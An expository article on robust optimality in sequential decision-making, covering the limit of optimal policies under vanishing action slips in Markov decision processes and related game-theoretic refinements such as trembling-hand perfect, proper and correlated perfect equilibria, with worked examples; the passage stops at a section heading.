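# Robust optimality: the limit of optimal policies under small perturbations, and whether learning algorithms should converge to it

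## What is a robust optimum, and why would anyone want one?

In the theory of sequential decisions, a robust optimum is the limit of the policies (rules for choosing actions) that are best for someone who occasionally does something other than intended, as these slips become rarer and rarer. Taking this limit is useful because many decision problems have several best policies, and some of those are best only if the decision maker never slips. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea to game theory in 1975, where it is called the trembling hand. With a single decision maker, there are no opponents' mistakes to consider.

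### Policies and values

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each time step the agent is in some state and picks one of the available actions. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects future states and rewards. One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The state is its battery charge, high or low, and the actions are to search, to wait or (when the charge is low) to go home and recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 for a flat battery, because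 somebody has to rescue the robot.

A policy gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. The value of a policy in a state is the expected total reward from starting there and following the policy. If the process never ends, that total may be infinite, so rewards are usually discounted. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^(k−1), where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

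An optimal policy can mean one with the highest value from the state in which the process starts, or one with the highest value from every state. The difference matters when something goes wrong and the process ends up in a state that the policy would not normally reach.

### A ledge and a path

A walker stands at a fork and can take a ledge or a path. On either route, the walker moves once, straight ahead or sideways, and then the walk ends. Moving straight ahead earns a reward of 10 on both routes. Moving sideways earns 0 on the path and −100 on the ledge. There is no discounting.

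A walker could plan to choose the path, go straight ahead on it, and step off the ledge if she ever finds herself there. This plan has a value of 10 from the fork, the maximum possible, because a walker who follows it never reaches the ledge. It is therefore optimal from the start. A policy's value at the start weights what happens in each state by the probability of reaching that state, so optimality from the start doesn't constrain behaviour in states the policy never reaches.

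We can fix this without considering mistakes by requiring a policy to achieve the highest value from every state, including those it never reaches. Sutton and Barto compare policies this way, and it rules out the plan to step off the ledge. But it doesn't settle the choice at the fork, where the ledge and the path both yield 10, so taking the ledge is still as optimal as taking the path. Selten found a similar gap in game theory. His earlier notion of perfection was meant to exclude bad behaviour in unreached parts of a game, but in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* he conceded that it did not remove all the difficulties there.

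So let the walker slip. At the step along the route, with probability ε, chance replaces the intended action by one of the two actions drawn at random. Half of those draws land on the intended action anyway, so a real slip has probability ε/2. For a walker who means to go straight ahead, the values become

ledge: (1 − ε/2) × 10 + (ε/2) × (−100) = 10 − 55ε

path: (1 − ε/2) × 10 + (ε/2) × 0 = 10 − 5ε

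With ε = 0.1, the values are 4.5 against 9.5, and with ε = 0.01 they are 9.45 against 9.95. The path is better for every positive ε, so the limit of the best policies as ε shrinks to 0 is also "take the path". At ε = 0 the two options tie, so both are optimal, but only taking the path is the limit.

This calculation left the choice at the fork free of slips. If the walker can also slip there, and end up on the wrong route with probability ε/2, the strange plan gets its comeuppance too:

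| Plan | No slips | Slips at every step | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path; straight ahead on either route | 10 | 10 − 5ε − 25ε² | 9.95 |
| Ledge; straight ahead on either route | 10 | 10 − 55ε + 25ε² | 9.45 |
| Path; sideways if ever on the ledge | 10 | 10 − 60ε + 30ε² | 9.40 |

All three plans are optimal from the start state if there are no trembles. Once trembles are possible, the third is worse than deliberately walking the ledge, because a wrong turn at the fork almost certainly leads to a fall. Trembles break the tie between the routes and rule out the bad action in the state that the third plan would otherwise never reach.

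### Is it worth having?

A walker with a perfectly steady foot loses nothing by taking the path, and an unsteady walker gains about 50ε. A walker therefore has reason to take the path without knowing ε, as long as they believe it might not be zero.

A sceptic can object that the gain shrinks to zero as the chance of a slip does. The objection is fair in this example, where the path is better by only 0.00005 if ε is one in a million. The benefit of a good tie-break is only as large as the real chance of a mistake times the loss it causes, and someone with a realistic estimate of both can use that estimate directly.

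Exact ties are common in states the policy never reaches, because what one plans to do there doesn't affect the payoff from the start. This answers a related complaint, that exact ties are too rare for a theory of tie-breaking to matter. Montes-de-Oca (2013) observed that optimization problems do not always have a unique solution and that slightly perturbing the costs can restore uniqueness, but it matters what one perturbs. Adding a small random amount to the payoffs breaks the tie towards whichever route happened to gain, which could easily be the ledge. Only perturbing the actions reflects the effect of mistakes, and it breaks the tie towards the route on which errors do less harm.

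A deeper disagreement is over whether a rational person should plan around her own errors at all. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, a concept from game theory, each player allows for tiny mistakes by the others but none by herself. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, find this odd. They ask why a player would risk making a mistake later, if mistakes are possible at all, when she could secure her favourite payoff now. This argument won't persuade someone who is certain that she won't make mistakes. For a single decision maker, whether to allow for her own mistakes is nearly the whole question, because a walker who assigns no chance to her own slips has no reason to prefer the path.

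### The definition

The idea is easier to state exactly if we treat the slips as part of the environment and leave the policy unchanged. Sutton and Barto do this in *Monte Carlo Methods*, another chapter of their textbook, though their purpose is to find the best a learner can do when it must try every action from time to time. They imagine a new environment with the same states and actions as the original. When the agent takes an action, the new environment carries it out with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, it picks an action uniformly at random and carries that out instead. This fits their general rule that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including the motors of a robot's own arm.

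Let p(s′, r | s, a) be the probability, in the original problem, of moving to state s′ with reward r after action a in state s, and let A(s) be the set of actions available in s. The perturbed problem M(ε) has the same states, actions and discounting, and its probabilities are

P(s′, r | s, a) = (1 − ε) · p(s′, r | s, a) + ε · (average of p(s′, r | s, b) over all b in A(s))

The best achievable value V in M(ε) then satisfies

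V(s) = (1 − ε) · (largest Q(s, a) over all a in A(s)) + ε · (average of Q(s, a) over all a in A(s))

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward of actually carrying out a in s, plus γ times the expected V of the state that follows. At each state, in other words, the agent gets its best option most of the time and an average option the rest of the time.

Sutton and Barto show that doing as well as possible in M(ε) is the same as doing as well as possible in the original problem with policies that give every action in a state s a probability of at least ε/|A(s)|, where |A(s)| is the number of actions in s. Such policies are fully mixed, meaning that no available action has probability zero. Unreached states then stop being a problem, because any state that some sequence of actions could lead to has a positive chance of occurring, and a bad plan for it lowers the expected return.

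A policy π is a **robust optimum** of the original problem if some sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … converges to π, where each πₙ is optimal from every state in the problem perturbed with tremble size εₙ, and the εₙ are positive and shrink to zero. Convergence means that for every state and action, the probability of intending that action under πₙ approaches its probability under π.

With finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, at least one robust optimum always exists. Every M(ε) is an ordinary Markov decision process, so it has an optimal policy that never randomizes. (Randomizing over actions only averages their values, and an average can't exceed the highest value.) There are only finitely many policies that never randomize, so as the tremble size ε runs through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, at least one of them must be optimal for infinitely many tremble sizes. Choosing that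 policy for each of those sizes gives a constant sequence of optimal policies, so its limit is that same policy, which is therefore a robust optimum.

A robust optimum need not be unique. If slips do equal harm on two optimal routes, the routes stay tied at every ε and both are robust optima. Drawing slips uniformly is a convention, and the limit can be a different policy if some slips are more likely than others.

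### What it is not

Two other ideas sit close enough to cause trouble.

The robust optimum differs from the fixed-noise optimum, which is the best policy when ε keeps a given size. A walker who missteps once in twenty steps should solve the problem with ε = 0.1 rather than take ε to zero. In the example, both approaches choose the path, because it is best at every positive ε. But if the ledge gave even slightly more reward than the path, the robust optimum would be the ledge, while the path would still be best at a realistic ε. The robust optimum therefore accounts for mistakes only to break ties between policies that are equally good without noise, and doesn't protect against a known error rate.

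The other is worst-case robustness, which is what "robust" normally means in control theory and reinforcement learning, so the shared term is misleading. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible models, and the goal is to find the policy whose value is highest under the most harmful model in the set. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example of how this can differ from ordinary optimization. One action leads to an outcome worth 10 with a probability known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise to nothing. A second action leads to the same outcome with probability exactly 0.7, so it is worth 7. The first action is worth 7.5 if we use the midpoint probability of 0.75, but only 6 in the worst case, so the two criteria rank the actions differently. More data about the average would not resolve this disagreement, because the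 criteria measure different things.

The worst-case approach also has a version of the slipping hand. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, consider an agent whose action is, with probability α, chosen by an adversary to do the most damage possible. They prove that this is a special case of the robust Markov decision process. They also report that in simulated robot-control tasks, training against such an adversary improved performance even when no disturbance occurred. This is a practical argument for some kind of robustness, but it concerns disturbances of a definite size. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a variant in which the adversary changes every action by up to a fixed amount.

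Random slips and an adversary favor the same route in the ledge example, but they can favor different routes when each has ten actions instead of two. Suppose the right action yields 10 on either route. On the path, the nine wrong actions all yield 0. On the ledge, one wrong action yields −20 and the other eight yield 10. Random slips now reduce the expected reward by 9ε on the path and only 3ε on the ledge, so the ledge is the robust optimum. An adversary who takes over with probability α would choose the −20 action, reducing the expected reward by 30α on the ledge and 10α on the path. The path is therefore better against the adversary for every positive α, and it remains the limiting policy as α shrinks to zero. The two concepts differ in whether the disturbance is random or adversarial, as well as in its size.

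Robust and ordinary optimality are still connected when the set of possible models is small. For problems where the goal is to maximize long-run average reward per step, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) bounds how much the worst case can lower that reward. At least one policy that is optimal for the undisturbed model comes within that bound of the best worst-case result, so anyone who can tolerate an error of that size can ignore the adversary and solve the ordinary problem. The guarantee may not cover every such policy, so if there are several, someone still has to choose among them.

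### Names, and two questions

The limit of optimal policies under shrinking trembles has no standard name. "Robust optimum" is usable, but a similar term already has another meaning. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses "optimal robust policy" for a policy that is optimal in the worst case. In operations research, *Asymptotic linear programming and policy improvement for singularly perturbed Markov decision processes* (1999) looks for a "uniformly optimal" control. Game theorists would say "perfect", and *Perfect equilibria in stochastic games* (1991) extends trembling-hand perfection to stochastic games, which are Markov decision processes with several players. The idea has to be pieced together from these literatures and from reinforcement learning textbooks, where the perturbed problem appears as a step in proving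 a different result.

This definition raises two questions. The first is whether it is the right definition of a good policy. It handles the ledge and the path well, but that example is an easy case because the payoffs are exactly equal, the slips are pure chance, and nothing in the world reacts to what kind of walker is coming.

The other question is whether designers should require a learning algorithm, which doesn't know at first where the ledges are, to converge to such a policy. Requiring a learner to end up with a particular policy can lead to harmful behavior along the way. A summary in the online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal* describes agents that are certain to act optimally in the end. These agents have to explore a great deal, and one may cripple itself first, then act optimally from then on, given its crippled position.

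## How does game theory define solutions that survive small mistakes?

Game theorists have argued about the first of these questions since the 1970s, for situations with several decision makers. They start from the Nash equilibrium, which gives each player a strategy (a policy, in reinforcement learning terms) such that no player can gain by changing only her own. With a single player, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal policy, as Garrido-Merchán proves, so it has the same problem with ties. The problem is worse with several players, because each strategy only has to be best against what the others actually do. A player loses nothing by planning a foolish response to moves the others never make.

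### Selten's definition

The remedy in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* works like this:

1. Give every action of every player a minimum probability greater than zero. The minimums may differ from one action to another. Players can randomize as they like within these limits, and the game with this restriction is the perturbed game.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game. Any action that isn't a best response to the others has exactly its minimum probability there, because the player would shift anything above the minimum to a better action.
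3. Let the minimums shrink to zero and follow a sequence of these equilibria to a limit.

The limit is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, or a perfect equilibrium for short.

The proof that every finite game has a perfect equilibrium is short if we take Nash's theorem for granted. Nash applied Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the rule that assigns to each combination of strategies the players' best responses. Kakutani's theorem requires the set of available strategies to be closed, bounded and convex, and the set keeps these properties when we impose minimum probabilities. Every perturbed game therefore has an equilibrium. These equilibria all lie in one closed and bounded set of probabilities, so by compactness some subsequence of them converges.

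The limit is also an equilibrium of the original game. If an action has positive probability in the limit, its probability eventually stays above the shrinking minimum, and from then on the action is a best response in the perturbed games. Payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so the action is still a best response in the limit.

The proof for a single decision maker doesn't need compactness, because one deterministic policy is optimal for infinitely many tremble sizes. In a game, the equilibrium may require randomization, with probabilities that shift a little whenever the minimums change. Selten's own theorem covers finite games with any number of moves, as long as the players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did.

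An equivalent test is easier to use for games in which everyone moves once and simultaneously. An equilibrium is perfect if some sequence of fully mixed strategies converges to it and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to every member of that sequence. *Using Simulated Annealing to Calculate the Trembles of Trembling Hand Perfection* describes a version by the economist Roger Myerson in which every strategy has positive probability, but only best responses have a probability above ε.

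### Three equilibria, one survivor

Garrido-Merchán works through a small game in which two players share a payoff. One player picks the row and the other picks the column.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 |

The combinations (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d) are all Nash equilibria, and all pay 1, the highest possible payoff. If the column player intends c but plays d with probability 0.01, action a earns 0.99 and action b earns 1, so (a, c) is not perfect. The same calculation with the roles reversed eliminates (b, d), because d pays 0 whenever the row player plays a by mistake. Only (b, c) is perfect, because each of its actions pays 1 whatever the other player does.

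A planner who controlled both players would reach the same answer. If each player slips with probability 0.01, the bad outcome (a, d) occurs with probability 0.0099 under (a, c) or (b, d), but with probability 0.0001 under (b, c), because both players must slip at once.

Action b weakly dominates action a if b is never worse than a and sometimes better. No perfect equilibrium of a game with simultaneous moves uses a weakly dominated action. When every combination of the others' actions has positive probability, including those where b does better, a is strictly worse on average. Players therefore choose a with only the minimum allowed probability in every perturbed equilibrium, and that probability goes to zero in the limit. The converse also holds in two-player games, where every equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies is perfect. It can fail with three or more players, because Selten's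 model assumes that players make mistakes independently, and sometimes only correlated mistakes would justify an action.

Trembles never remove a strict equilibrium, one in which each player would do worse by switching. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If one player intends B but slips to A with probability δ, the other earns 1 − δ by choosing B and 2δ by choosing A. B is better as long as δ is below 1/3, so "both choose B" is perfect, even though it gives each player half as much as "both choose A".

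Selten's definition differs from the robust optimum because it considers changes by only one player at a time. A planner choosing for both players would never choose B, but under Selten's definition a group can remain in a bad convention even when everyone wants the same thing.

### Whole plans or single moves

When a game has several moves, the definition of a solution must specify whether a mistake replaces a player's entire plan or only the action at one decision point.

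The ledge example shows why this matters. Suppose a slip replaces the walker's whole plan with another. When she doesn't slip, each of her best plans earns exactly 10, whether it takes the ledge or the path. Slips reduce her return by the same amount whichever of these plans she intended, so the plans remain tied. Slips favor the path only if they happen at single steps.

Selten similarly concluded that a game's normal form, a table of whole strategies and their payoffs, doesn't show whether behavior in unreached parts of the game is sensible. He therefore introduced the "agent normal form", in which a separate agent acts at each of a player's decision points. Each agent has the same payoffs as the player and trembles independently of the others.

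Whole-plan trembles make more sense as uncertainty about who the opponent is than as accidental mistakes, since people rarely follow an entire wrong plan by accident. *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) considers nearby games in which payoffs are slightly different and players have a small chance of being "behavioral types", who follow a fixed pattern of behavior. For almost all payoffs, the equilibria of the original game that are approximated by equilibria of these nearby games are exactly the perfect equilibria with whole-plan trembles.

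### Trusting oneself

When trembles occur at single moves, a perfect equilibrium can include a weakly dominated strategy. Suppose Alice can do a job herself or hand it to Bob, and both earn 1 if whoever does it gets it right and 0 otherwise. "Do it myself, correctly" weakly dominates "hand it to Bob" because it earns 1 for certain. But if Alice's minimum probability of botching the job is twice Bob's, handing it over is her best choice in every perturbed game, so it is part of a perfect equilibrium. Blume and Meier point to this failure, which does not occur in games with simultaneous moves. The mathematician Jean-François Mertens even found a two-player game in which every perfect equilibrium of this kind uses a weakly dominated strategy.

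In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, Alice ignores her own future mistakes and does the job herself. This isn't a repair if she really is clumsier than Bob, because then she should hand the job to him. But the theory that allows her to do so violates dominance. With a single decision maker, quasi-perfection only requires a policy that is optimal from every state, so it rules out neither the ledge nor the path.

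*Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) studies a coordination problem in which it also matters whether a player's own slips count. Each player prepares either a rewarding action or a safe one, sees a noisy signal of what the other has prepared, and then decides whether to go ahead. A player who slips prepares the rewarding action, but goes ahead only if the signal suggests the other has prepared it too. If signals are accurate enough and players are patient enough, trembles of a given size eliminate the safe equilibrium, because players do better by waiting for a partner who has slipped. If players who slipped went ahead regardless of the signal, a player's own slips could end the game in a mismatch, and waiting would be worth less.

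Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed in 1982, is a weaker requirement that avoids some of these problems. It uses trembles only to determine what a player should believe about the past when something unexpected happens. Her action must be best given those beliefs, but only in the limit, where the trembles have vanished. Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, as *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium an extension* states, but some sequential equilibria are not perfect. In the shared-payoff game, (a, c) is sequential. The walker's plan to take the ledge is also sequential, provided that she would go straight ahead on either route.

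Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, prove that quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria coincide in generic games, meaning for all payoffs outside a negligible set. Together with an earlier theorem by Lawrence Blume and William Zame, this covers perfect equilibria too. The choice among the three can still matter for breaking ties, because payoffs that tie exactly lie in the negligible set.

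### Costly mistakes, and which sequence to believe

Perfection allows any pattern of small mistakes, including patterns in which disasters are as likely as trifles. Adding a column to the shared-payoff game shows the effect:

| | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The column player would never choose e on purpose, because c is better whatever the row player does. But suppose the column player intends c and slips to d and to e with probability 0.01 each. Action a then earns the row player 0.97 and b earns 0.96, so adding e has made (a, c) a perfect equilibrium.

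Myerson objected to this kind of sensitivity in 1978 and proposed the proper equilibrium. It adds the condition that if one action gives a player a lower payoff than another, the player chooses it with at most ε times the other's probability. When the row player intends a, the column player loses 1 by slipping from c to d and 2 by slipping to e, so slips to e must be far rarer than slips to d. With probabilities of 0.01 for d and 0.0001 for e, action a earns 0.9898 and b earns 0.9996. The only proper equilibrium is (b, c), which is the desired result.

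Properness suits mistakes that come from carelessness, since people pay more attention when more is at stake. It doesn't suit a robot with a faulty motor, which is no less likely to jam at the edge of a cliff than anywhere else. Garrido-Merchán compares properness to a Boltzmann policy in reinforcement learning, which makes an action's probability fall exponentially as its value falls.

Both (a, c) and (b, c) are perfect in the larger game, because Selten's definition requires an equilibrium to survive at least one sequence of trembles, and each survives a different one. A stricter definition, called strict perfection, requires an equilibrium to survive every sequence, but some games, including this one, then have no solution. If e is more than half as likely as d, the row player's best action is a, and if it is less than half as likely, her best action is b. The column player's best action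 is always c, because the row player might play a. So no equilibrium, randomized or not, survives both kinds of tremble.

Elon Kohlberg and Mertens responded to such cases in 1986 by defining stability for sets of equilibria rather than single equilibria. A stable set is a closed set of equilibria, as small as possible, such that every slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. At least one stable set always exists. Here (a, c) and (b, c) together form one, but the row player still can't tell from this what to do. To choose, she has to know or assume something about the column player's slips. A single decision maker faces the same problem with her own slips.

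### When the mediator makes the mistakes

The definitions so far assume that players make mistakes independently. A correlated equilibrium lets players coordinate through a mediator, who draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player her own part. Each player does best by obeying as long as the others obey. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (Huang, Kline and Man, 2025) applies Selten's idea to the mediator. It requires a sequence of fully mixed distributions that converges to the equilibrium. For every action that the mediator recommends with positive probability in the limit, obeying must be a best response all along the sequence.

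At least one correlated perfect equilibrium always exists, because every ordinary perfect equilibrium is also correlated perfect. Multiplying the players' independent tremble probabilities together gives a pattern of mediator errors that supports the same equilibrium. Correlated perfect equilibrium also excludes weakly dominated actions. In the original shared-payoff game, any lottery over (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d) is a correlated equilibrium, but only (b, c) with certainty is correlated perfect.

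A lottery over two correlated equilibria is always another correlated equilibrium, so the correlated equilibria form a convex set. Huang and colleagues prove that the correlated perfect equilibria form a finite union of convex polyhedra, but this union need not be convex. To test whether a correlated equilibrium is perfect, they consider plans that specify which recommendations each player disobeys and how, limited to recommendations that occur in the equilibrium. For each combination of recommended actions, they add up what each player would gain by following the plan if the others obeyed. The equilibrium is not perfect if, for some plan, this total is never negative and is sometimes positive.

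Their example is a game with three players. If the third player chooses y, the first two players' actions don't affect anyone's payoff. If she chooses x, the first two are in conflict. The first gets 3 and the second gets nothing when both play y or both play z, and the payoffs are reversed when one plays y and the other z. The first two also have a cautious action, x. "Everyone plays y" and "the first two play z and the third plays y" are both correlated perfect, but a coin flip between them is not.

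To see why, suppose the mediator might tell each of the first two players either y or z, and has sent the third player x by mistake. In all four combinations, one of the first two would gain 2 by switching to x and the other would lose 1. These always sum to +1, so no weighting of the mediator's errors can make both players willing to obey. When each player has only one possible recommendation, the errors can be weighted so that the losses offset the gains. Randomizing between two robust arrangements can therefore produce one that is not robust.

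The balancing requires an unusual pattern of errors. To support "everyone plays y", Huang and colleagues use errors in which a particular double mistake is more than twice as likely as a particular single one (7ε against 3ε). Myerson's earlier acceptable correlated equilibrium rules this out because it requires slips by larger groups of players to be vastly rarer than slips by smaller groups. Huang and colleagues reply that a single fault in a matching algorithm or a communication channel can easily cause several wrong messages at once. That seems right for shared machinery but much less convincing for people who make mistakes separately.

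Another advantage of their definition is that adding a copy of an existing action changes nothing. Uniform trembles lack this property, because players slip into two copies of a bad action twice as often as into one.

*Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) had already combined trembles with correlation for games with several moves. It computes the limit from a linear program with exponentially many variables. This still takes only polynomial time because an algorithm can quickly find a violated constraint in the dual program if one exists.

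### An objection from poker

Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, argues that the standard refinements are the wrong ones for actual play. His example is a simplified poker game. Each player puts in 0.50, and player 1 sees a hand that is equally likely to be winning or losing. Player 1 then bets 0, 1 or 2, and player 2 calls or folds without seeing the hand.

In equilibrium, player 1 always bets 2 with a winning hand. With a losing hand, she bets 2 with probability 2/3 and otherwise bets nothing. Player 2 calls a bet of 2 with probability 1/3. Player 1 never bets 1, and player 2 can plan to call such a bet with any probability between 1/2 and 2/3 without giving her a reason to make it. Equilibrium alone therefore doesn't determine how often player 2 should call if player 1 bets 1 anyway.

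If every action has the same minimum probability, player 2 calls a bet of 1 with probability 2/3 in the perfect equilibrium. If player 2 called less often, betting 1 with a winning hand would be a mistake, so player 1 would do it only at the minimum rate. A bet of 1 would then be at least as likely to come from a losing hand as from a winning one. Calling would at least break even, while folding would lose 0.50, so player 2 should always call, which contradicts the assumption. At 2/3, player 1 loses nothing by betting 1 with a winning hand. She can therefore do so twice as often as with a losing hand, which makes player 2 indifferent between calling and folding. Quasi-perfect equilibrium gives the same probability.

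Ganzfried objects that this assumes too many mistakes. Player 2 has seen only one, and has no reason to suppose that player 1 might do anything. He proposes that player 2 should assume an opponent who is as rational as possible, given that she has bet 1. In his observable perfect equilibrium, the only constraint is a minimum on the total probability of the observed action, so player 1 can make the mistake with whichever hand lowers her payoff less. If player 2 calls with probability α, betting 1 lowers her payoff by 2/3 − α with a winning hand and by 2α − 1 with a losing one. These losses are equal when α = 5/9, which gives the only observable perfect equilibrium. Every two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall has such an equilibrium, and solving a series of linear programs finds one in polynomial time.

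The answer of 2/3 depends heavily on giving every action the same minimum probability, which Selten's definition doesn't require. If player 1's minimum for betting 1 is twice as high with a winning hand as with a losing one, player 2 is indifferent, and every calling probability from 1/2 to 2/3 is part of a perfect equilibrium. Ganzfried notes the indifference in a footnote, though he draws a different conclusion from it. Perfection therefore doesn't prescribe a bad response to the bet, but only because it hardly restricts the response.

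Properness does better when applied to player 1's plans for both hands together. If one of the two mistakes loses more than the other, it must be far rarer, so a bet of 1 would almost certainly reveal the hand, and player 2 would always call or always fold. Neither response is part of an equilibrium, so the two mistakes must lose the same amount, which again gives 5/9. In this game, at least, a refinement from 1978 already gives the number that Ganzfried wants, although his method has the practical advantage of considering only the mistakes that player 2 has seen.

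Ganzfried's argument for calling with probability 5/9 is weaker than his calculation of it. He recommends it when player 2 has no information about the type of mistake and considers both types equally likely. But a player who believed that would always call, since calling breaks even and folding loses 0.50. Calling with probability 5/9 is better understood as a precaution, because the opponent then loses the same amount from either mistake. Ganzfried accepts that any real information about opponents should take priority, and he finds it most natural to suppose that someone who bets 1 thinks 1 is the right amount. In that case player 2 should call half the time. None of these refinements singles out that answer, because they all treat the bet as a slip by a player who knows the correct strategy.

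## What does the limit guarantee for a single decision maker?

The limit is much simpler for a single decision maker than in games. In a finite problem with discounted rewards, one policy is optimal for every small enough tremble. That policy is also optimal without trembles, and it breaks ties in favor of routes where mistakes lose little reward, but it can still be very dangerous.

### One policy for all small trembles

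Take a policy that never randomizes. Let P(ε) be the matrix of its probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in the perturbed problem M(ε), and let r(ε) be the list of its expected rewards in each state. Its values in all the states are then

V(ε) = (I − γP(ε))⁻¹ r(ε)

where I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. Every entry of P(ε) and r(ε) has the form a + bε. Cramer's rule, which expresses the solution of a linear system as a ratio of determinants, therefore makes each value a ratio of two polynomials in ε. The denominator is never zero, because γ is below 1.

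The difference between two policies' values in a given state is another ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero for every ε or zero for only finitely many. There are finitely many states and finitely many policies that never randomize, so there are finitely many such differences. So there is some ε₀ > 0 below which none of them changes sign, and the ranking of these policies stays the same in every state. A policy that is optimal at one ε between 0 and ε₀ is optimal at every ε in that range.

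The earlier existence proof showed only that some policy is optimal for infinitely many tremble sizes. This stronger result means that a robust optimum is a policy that remains optimal for all small enough trembles.

The argument depends on finiteness. Suppose a walker can choose any distance x between 0 and 1 from the edge of a cliff. Walking closer to the edge is quicker, so she earns 11 − x. But she falls with probability ε/x (or 1, if ε/x is larger than 1), and then she gets −100. For small ε, her best distance is √(111ε), which is about 0.105 when ε = 0.0001 and about 0.011 when ε is one in a million, so no single distance is best for all small ε. As ε shrinks, the best distance converges to 0, which is the edge, where any positive ε makes a fall certain.

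In the finite case, the values are continuous at ε = 0, so a robust optimum is also optimal from every state in the original problem. Even if we required each perturbed policy to be optimal only from the start, the limit would still be optimal from every state that slips could reach, because a bad plan for such a state lowers the value at the start.

### How the limit breaks ties

Let V*(s) be the best achievable value from state s in the original problem, and let Q*(s, b) be the value of taking action b in s and acting optimally afterwards. The average cost of a tremble in s is

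L(s) = V*(s) − (average of Q*(s, b) over all b in A(s))

If a policy is optimal from every state in the original problem, its value from s in M(ε) is

V*(s) − ε · C(s) + terms of order ε²

where C(s) is the expected discounted total of L over the states that the policy visits when nothing goes wrong. The remaining terms come from trembles that follow an earlier tremble.

The robust optimum is a policy with the lowest C among those that are optimal from every state. If several share the lowest C, the ε² terms break the tie, and so on. Solving two ordinary decision problems gives the lowest C. The first is the original problem. The second keeps only the optimal actions in each state and gives a reward of −L(s) for every visit to s. L is 55 on the ledge, 5 on the path and 0 at the fork, which gives the values 10 − 55ε and 10 − 5ε from the original example. Since L(s) doesn't depend on which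 optimal action the agent intends in s, the first-order tie-break depends only on which states she passes through.

These losses apply when trembles are equally likely everywhere. Suppose chance replaces the walker's action with probability ε on the path but only ε/20 on the ledge, because she concentrates harder there. The ledge is now worth 10 − 2.75ε and the path 10 − 5ε, so the limit is the ledge. The ledge wins whenever she is more than eleven times as careful there as on the path. If the ratio of the two tremble probabilities kept crossing eleven as the trembles shrank, the best route would keep switching, and both routes would be limits.

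A Boltzmann policy also reverses the tie-break, because it makes mistakes exponentially rarer as the reward they lose grows. At temperature τ, the walker steps sideways with probability 1/(1 + e^(d/τ)), where d is the reward she would lose, which is 110 on the ledge and 10 on the path. With τ = 2, her expected loss is about 0.07 on the path and less than 10⁻²⁰ on the ledge. She should therefore take the ledge, and this remains true as τ goes to zero.

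Taking the limit means the decision maker doesn't need to know how often slips happen overall, but still has to know where they are more likely.

### A ledge that pays 11

The tie-break does nothing when there is no tie. Suppose going straight ahead earns 11 on the ledge and still 10 on the path. With slips only along the route, the values are

ledge: (1 − ε/2) × 11 + (ε/2) × (−100) = 11 − 55.5ε

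path: 10 − 5ε

The ledge is better whenever ε is below 1/50.5, or about 0.0198, so the limit takes the ledge.

For a walker with ε = 0.01, the ledge is also the right choice if the rewards measure what matters to her, since it is worth 10.445 and the path 9.95. With ε = 0.05, the ledge is worth only 8.225 and the path 9.75, but the limit is still the ledge. Increasing the penalty for falling from 100 to a million wouldn't change the limit either, although the ledge would then be better only for ε below about two in a million.

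In general, a route whose reward is g higher without slips remains better until ε reaches roughly g divided by the difference in C. The theorem guarantees that this threshold is positive but does not estimate its size. A designer who wants to use a robust optimum should therefore also compute the threshold and compare it with the real error rate.

### Patience and the order of limits

The discount factor matters as much as the tremble size when a mistake is irreversible. For example, suppose a settler chooses once between two homes. The first gives a reward of 11 per step but is beside a trap. At the end of each step there, she dies with probability ε/2, after which she receives no reward. The second home gives a reward of 10 per step, and mistakes there are harmless.

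Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ puts it on the same scale as a reward per step. The home far from the trap is then worth 10, and the home beside it is worth

11(1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γε/2)

| Discount factor | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.36 | 10.48 | 10.95 |
| 0.999 | 1.83 | 7.34 | 10.48 |
| 0.9999 | 0.22 | 1.83 | 7.33 |

The home beside the trap eventually becomes better if the trembles shrink at any fixed discount factor, but it eventually becomes worse if the settler grows more patient at any fixed tremble size. Whether it is better when both limits are taken therefore depends on which is taken first.

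Living beside the trap is better when ε is below (1 − γ)/(5γ). A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so she should move away if the expected number of fatal slips within her horizon is more than about a tenth. This rule compares the slip rate with the horizon, and taking either to its limit first loses that comparison.

### When the limit is not optimal in the original problem

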